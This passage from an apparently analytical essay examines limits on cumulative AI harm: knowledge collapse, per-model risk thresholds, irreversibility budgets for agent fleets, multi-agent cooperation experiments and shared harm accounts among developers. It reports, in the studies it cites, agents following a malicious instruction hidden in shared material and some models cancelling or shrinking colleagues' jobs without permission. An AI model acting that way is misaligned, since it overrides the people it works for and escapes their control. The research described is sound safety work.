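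Attributing shares of the harm would mean linking particular AI products to explanations that people never wrote and lessons they never learned. It is also unsettled what to limit. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a threshold in a different variable, the speed at which an AI system that pools people's knowledge updates itself. Above that speed, no way of weighting the system's training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions.

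### Resistance, recovery and benefits

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes that these harms lead to a point of no return, objecting that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedbacks that make matters worse. People also notice what a technology is doing to them and organize against it, which may slow or reverse a harmful trend.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends, but Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, and expect AI to make it less effective. Resistance that succeeds today could still stop working later. Jedlička isn't offering reassurance either, since he thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

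Loss of knowledge is partly reversible even in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. If people stop using AI advice while the stock of knowledge is still large enough, their own efforts rebuild it. The loss becomes permanent once the stock is too small to recover even without AI.

AI also adds to general knowledge, although the basic version of the model assumes it doesn't. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption for fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive, but accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the result, as in formal mathematics. When they add AI-generated knowledge to the model, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it unless AI can fully replace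 what people contribute.

Kallel and El Louadi also point to a long history of false alarms, including Socrates' warning in one of Plato's dialogues that writing will make people forgetful. They see this history as a reason for some scepticism, but acknowledge that writing stored the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

The benefits are easier to document than the harms. In one workplace study, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, and the least experienced staff improved most. Such studies measure gains to workers and companies but not effects on shared knowledge. Still, anyone who weighs benefits against risk would need evidence of a large loss before giving up these gains. Setting a limit at the safe end of the range where the threshold might lie would first require an estimate of that range.

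### Limits on one model at a time

Most thresholds in existing AI rules apply to what a single model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from "a model or system" would become intolerable. A company that kept this promise for every model could still add to cumulative harm that nobody had limited.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies and governments on setting these thresholds. They note that estimates of rare catastrophes may give a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear line. They therefore recommend "adequate margins of safety" to allow for errors in estimating risks and in judging how well safeguards work. They prefer to set "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, and to err on the side of safety where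 evidence is limited.

This margin is similar to the buffers used for fish and chemicals, but it is set around the danger point of a single model. Raman and colleagues consider the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical areas, such as widespread discrimination or job losses, the most likely source of insidious risk. But their advice focuses on the developers of individual models, because a few large models underlie so many products.

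European policymakers took the same approach in the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from December 2024. In the passage that Raman and colleagues quote, the draft asks developers to state when they would stop developing or releasing a model because they couldn't keep its risk below an unacceptable level.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closer to a common unit. AI companies describe their danger points in different ways, so the team translates them into expected harm:

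expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack a million times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1.2 million and the success rate to 1.2%, the harm rises to $720 million, and the model accounts for the extra $220 million. The team then adjusts this figure for how the developer releases the model, because a model that anyone can download and modify may do more harm than one available only through the developer's service.

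Dollars of harm can be added up, unlike resilience or influence, but the total is only as reliable as its inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for attack numbers, success rates and the effects of release as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be too small to detect in so uncertain a total. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

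They use a different test for AI that automates AI research, which could increase many risks at once. They measure the usual rate of AI progress and look for a model that clearly exceeds it. The test works like an early-warning signal, since it can show that progress is speeding up but not how close the danger is.

A limit on each model doesn't cap total harm, even when everyone uses the same unit. If a rule allowed each model to add up to $1 billion of expected harm a year, ten models that each added $220 million would all comply but could together add $2.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI as the baseline for each model. If regulators instead used the models already on the market, each new model might seem to add very little harm while the total kept growing.

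### A short record and no past collapses

The environmental methods rely on evidence that hardly exists for AI. Planetary boundaries are based on thousands of years of stable conditions, fisheries scientists have records of fish stocks that collapsed, and toxicologists can test chemicals on animals. By contrast, ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and no society has yet functioned without depending on human labour.

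History is only a rough guide to where a threshold might lie. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. If she is right, we can't take reassurance from those collapses or use them to locate a modern threshold.

AI also changes while people study it. The geology of an aquifer stays the same from one survey to the next, but in the model of knowledge collapse, the critical stock rises as AI becomes more accurate. An estimate based on today's systems could be too low by the time a government acts on it.

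A safe minimum standard can provide some protection without locating a threshold if it specifies practices instead of a quantity. Compulsory training for doctors already works somewhat like this. It keeps people learning even when AI gives good advice, and nobody has to measure the world's stock of medical knowledge to enforce it. This would be harder to apply to programmers who help strangers online, because nobody requires them to help.

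Researchers could also compare teams, companies or regions that adopt AI assistants at different times, as Kallel and El Louadi propose, to see how much their members cut back on public contributions such as shared code and documentation. This would show how people respond over the first few years. But a collapse would depend on what people do after their habits and institutions have adapted, which could be quite different.

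## Holding many AI agents and developers to one total

Someone has to be able to stop contributions before a total passes its limit. This is easiest when one company owns all the contributors, as with a fleet of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as ordering goods, moving money or deleting files). It is much harder among rival AI developers, because none of them can stop the others.

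### A running account of losses

Most safeguards for AI agents check one action at a time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) shows how this can fail, using the example of a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. The agents normally buy at different times and stay within that amount. Then a supplier's prices jump, which gives all of them a good reason to buy at once. Every order passes its own check, but together the orders commit the company to far more than anyone approved.

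Their remedy is an "irreversibility budget". Software outside the agents' control handles every action in four steps:

1. It identifies the kind of action from evidence such as the tool in use, not from the agent's own description. If it can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge that might fit.
2. It charges the action a high estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other remedies.
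3. It adds the charge to running totals for the agent, the agent's workflow and the whole company. If any total would exceed its budget, it blocks the action.
4. If the agent cancels the action, it refunds the charge.

In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. The charge to the budget is 52% of the order's value, which covers the loss on 95% of orders. A typical $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss on it is only $3,750. A budget of $250,000 covers 32 such orders. Their combined loss averages $120,000, or 48% of what the company can tolerate.

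Over 300 runs, fifty agents exceeded the tolerance every time with only single-order checks and never with the budget. The gap between the two conditions widened as the number of agents grew, because the tolerance stayed at $250,000.

| Number of agents | Average loss with checks on single orders | Average loss with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
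| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stops all buying once observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss data immediately, but at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 time steps late. The price spike lasted 50 steps, so the late breaker was hardly better than none. A breaker would be useless against harm that takes years to appear. A budget could still limit new actions in that case, but if its running total starts at zero, it leaves out harm from earlier actions.

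The budget also blocks useful work. It let through all the routine orders before the spike but only 14% of the orders during it, and then left little room for routine orders until the next period. Letting a human authority approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of the later orders but added $75,000 in exposure, which someone had knowingly accepted.

### Losses that arrive together

High charges protect the company partly because a bad result on one order is usually offset by a good result on another. Results don't offset each other this way when the same event spoils many orders at once. When the simulated price spike also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the account showed no overdraft. Raising the charges during the spike helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of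 runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than not reacting.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that pricing such correlated losses is the central open problem. They looked for the same pattern in 38,452 records of AI agents taking public tests. When agents working on different tasks met the same malicious instruction hidden in shared material, an average of 84% then took the same kind of outside action. The tests were built to expose such weaknesses, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

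Agents can also act alike without an attacker, especially if they are copies of one model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. After the larger server recovered from a failure, nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a record of one successful request there. All nine chose that server, so they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread requests better among agents running on two other models. Variety among agents might therefore also reduce correlated losses, though the experiment did not test that.

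### A budget when the tolerance is uncertain

The company in the simulation knows that it can tolerate $250,000 in losses. The software would enforce a budget of $2.5 million just as strictly, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a business's tolerance does not directly determine its budget. Even with a known tolerance, doubling the budget to $500,000 led to excessive losses in 33% of runs. Halving every charge had nearly the same effect, because it lets through the same orders as doubling the budget.

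Now suppose the company's lenders will withdraw if its losses pass a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 to $400,000. The table combines this range with the simulation's average recovery rates, assuming the agents use the whole budget.

| Budget | Average loss at normal recovery | Chance that lenders withdraw | Average loss if recovery falls to 25% | Chance that lenders withdraw |
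|---|---|---|---|---|
| $69,000 | $33,000 | 0% | $100,000 | 0% |
| $100,000 | $48,000 | 0% | $144,000 | 15% |
| $208,000 | $100,000 | 0% | $300,000 | 67% |
| $250,000 | $120,000 | 7% | $361,000 | 87% |

A company that wants to stay at the safe end of the range could choose a budget of $208,000 if it expects normal recovery, but only $69,000 if one event could spoil every order. The high charges allow for errors in estimating losses but not for uncertainty about the lenders, so the company still has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

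An unknown threshold does not weaken the enforcement, however. A purchasing agent may gain by breaking the limit, like the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but the software blocks the order, which puts the owner in the position of a single planner.

A daily budget suits losses that a company can earn back, but a total of permanent harm has to carry over from one period to the next. In one version of the simulation, agents spread a campaign of actions over three periods, and resetting the budget each period let 72% of the campaign through.

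### Whether agents keep to a target unaided

Agents that belong to different people may have no common ledger, so it matters how they behave without one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five AI models played 3,950 games with nearly the same rules as the ten-round game in Magdeburg. If the six players give less than 120 of their combined 240 units, there is a stated probability that everyone loses what they have left. A fair share is 20 units per player. The table shows games in which all six players were copies of one model.

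| Model | Average given at zero risk | Average given at 10% and 90% risk | Groups that reached 120, across all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

Four of the five models gave roughly a fair share at every risk above zero, and four gave even when there was no risk and giving could only lose them money. People respond much more to the level of risk. In the original experiment with these rules, half the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

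This looks more like a habit than a judgment about danger. The instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but removing the hints did not reduce any model's contributions. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, most models gave much less at zero risk. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna also distinguished low risk from high, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

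An agent that gives out of habit, without calculating its own gain, is less likely to exploit the others, which helps when agents share a limit. But giving exactly the fair share leaves no margin. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always fell just short of the target. A single copy of it could also make a group with five copies of Gemini fall short, and only 11 of 30 such groups reached the target. Groups of Claude or Grok could make up the shortfall because they gave more than they needed to.

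Good habits may also disappear among agents if users can earn more by replacing the agents that have them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies under selfish or public-spirited instructions and then turn them into code, so that running groups of up to 256 agents took little computation. In one game, everyone received 2 points per round if at least half the group contributed, and anyone who didn't contribute kept 1 point.

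Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever had earned more. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best), groups of four ended up at 57 and groups of 64 at 23. Under the game's payoffs, a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24, so the large groups gained nothing from having a target. By the end, 91% of the users in these large groups had chosen selfish instructions. This may be partly because one contribution is less likely to be decisive in a large group.

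Huynh and colleagues found a less uniform pattern when they simulated imitation among their five models. In a population of six agents, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, this lowered the share of groups reaching the target from 76% with randomly chosen models to 47%. In a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Both studies assume that users follow earnings alone, but habit, price or reputation may also influence real users.

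### Keeping within a budget but wasting it

A hard limit prevents overspending but does not ensure that agents use the allowance well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested this with a shared overnight computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the budget was too small to run all the jobs.

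When one agent served every researcher, Claude Opus 5 completed 64% of the most valuable work the budget allowed. With a separate agent for each researcher, it completed 30% if the agents could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other models cancelled or shrank their colleagues' jobs without permission several times per session.

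Adding a team leader improved the results at every team size. Teams of four and eight with a leader told to rank jobs by value outperformed the single agent serving everyone. A shared limit on harm would also require someone to decide which activities are worth allowing within it.

### The missing test of an unknown threshold

In the games that Huynh and colleagues ran, the target was always 120, and the players knew it. Willis and colleagues fixed their target at half the group. The teams sharing a computing budget faced a shortage rather than a threshold for disaster. These results therefore don't show whether agents would cooperate if nobody could tell them how much was enough.

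Two other studies come closer. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025), agents contributed to a shared project whose required funding could change between rounds, and they received conflicting reports of the amount required. With frequent rather than rare changes, the share of rounds in which the project was funded fell from 92% to 87% when each agent decided for itself. It fell from 81% to 71% when the group had to vote for one common contribution, perhaps because everyone then acted on the same mistaken report. But the threshold was moving as well as uncertain, so the drop can't be attributed to uncertainty alone. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, are also old.

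In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) hid the threshold from ten copies of a small model and varied how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see. The group's total payoff was 3,628 when agents saw only a summary of the last round, and 2,793 when every agent could see all the others' choices. As visibility increased between these extremes, the payoff fell, recovered and fell again. The researchers think that agents copied one another's low contributions. If so, openness alone may not keep contributors doing their share. The researchers ran no version with a known threshold, so the experiment can't show how hiding it affected the results.

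Researchers could easily test this directly by having models play the Magdeburg game with both the known target of 120 and the uncertain one. If models divided the average target by six, their groups would give 120 in both versions and have a 54% chance of safety in the uncertain version. The more interesting question is whether models would still give a fair share when no single target defined it.

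### A common account for rival developers

Developers would need an outside body, such as a regulator or an international agency, to track their combined harm. That body would need the power to block a model's release. It would also need a reliable way to count harm toward the total, so the limit couldn't cover many of the diffuse harms from AI.

Developers would have to share one account in which no unit can be used twice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a budget people can spend twice measures a problem without controlling it. Suppose 10 units remain, and five developers each check the balance and use 8 before anyone updates it. Each believes it has complied, but together they exceed the limit by 30. Giving each developer 2 units in advance would prevent this, though someone would have to choose the shares, and any share a developer didn't need would go unused.

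The order of approval also matters. In the earlier example of expected harm from cyberattacks, each new model added $220 million a year, so a shared budget of $1 billion would have room for only four such models. If the regulator approved them in order of arrival, developers would have a reason to apply early, perhaps before they had finished making a model safe. The regulator would also have to count the full expected harm of a downloadable model against the budget at release, because its developer can't recall the copies.

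Without a regulator, developers would be in much the same position as the players with chips, and an uncertain threshold could give each a reason to break the limit unless a separate penalty applied. It helps that there are only a few leading developers.

Developers could fund research to try to reduce the uncertainty. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models players who can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. The information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, however much the whole group stands to lose. Groups are more successful when information is cheap and less successful when it is expensive. When buyers share what they learn, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk. False information is most harmful when it comes from well-connected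 players. If developers behave similarly, they will spend too little on finding the threshold, which is a reason for governments to fund the research and publish the results.

Even discussing a common limit can expose developers to lawsuits. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

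The companies have to defend themselves over public statements, though an allegation doesn't establish that they made an agreement or that one would be illegal. A formal deal to share out a fixed total would be easier to challenge, since cartels also divide up markets. A cap on harm may be easier to defend than a cap on sales, because a developer could still sell more by making its models safer. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

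If a government set the limit by law, developers would not have to agree on it. But the law would bind only developers within that government's jurisdiction, and those elsewhere could keep adding to the total.
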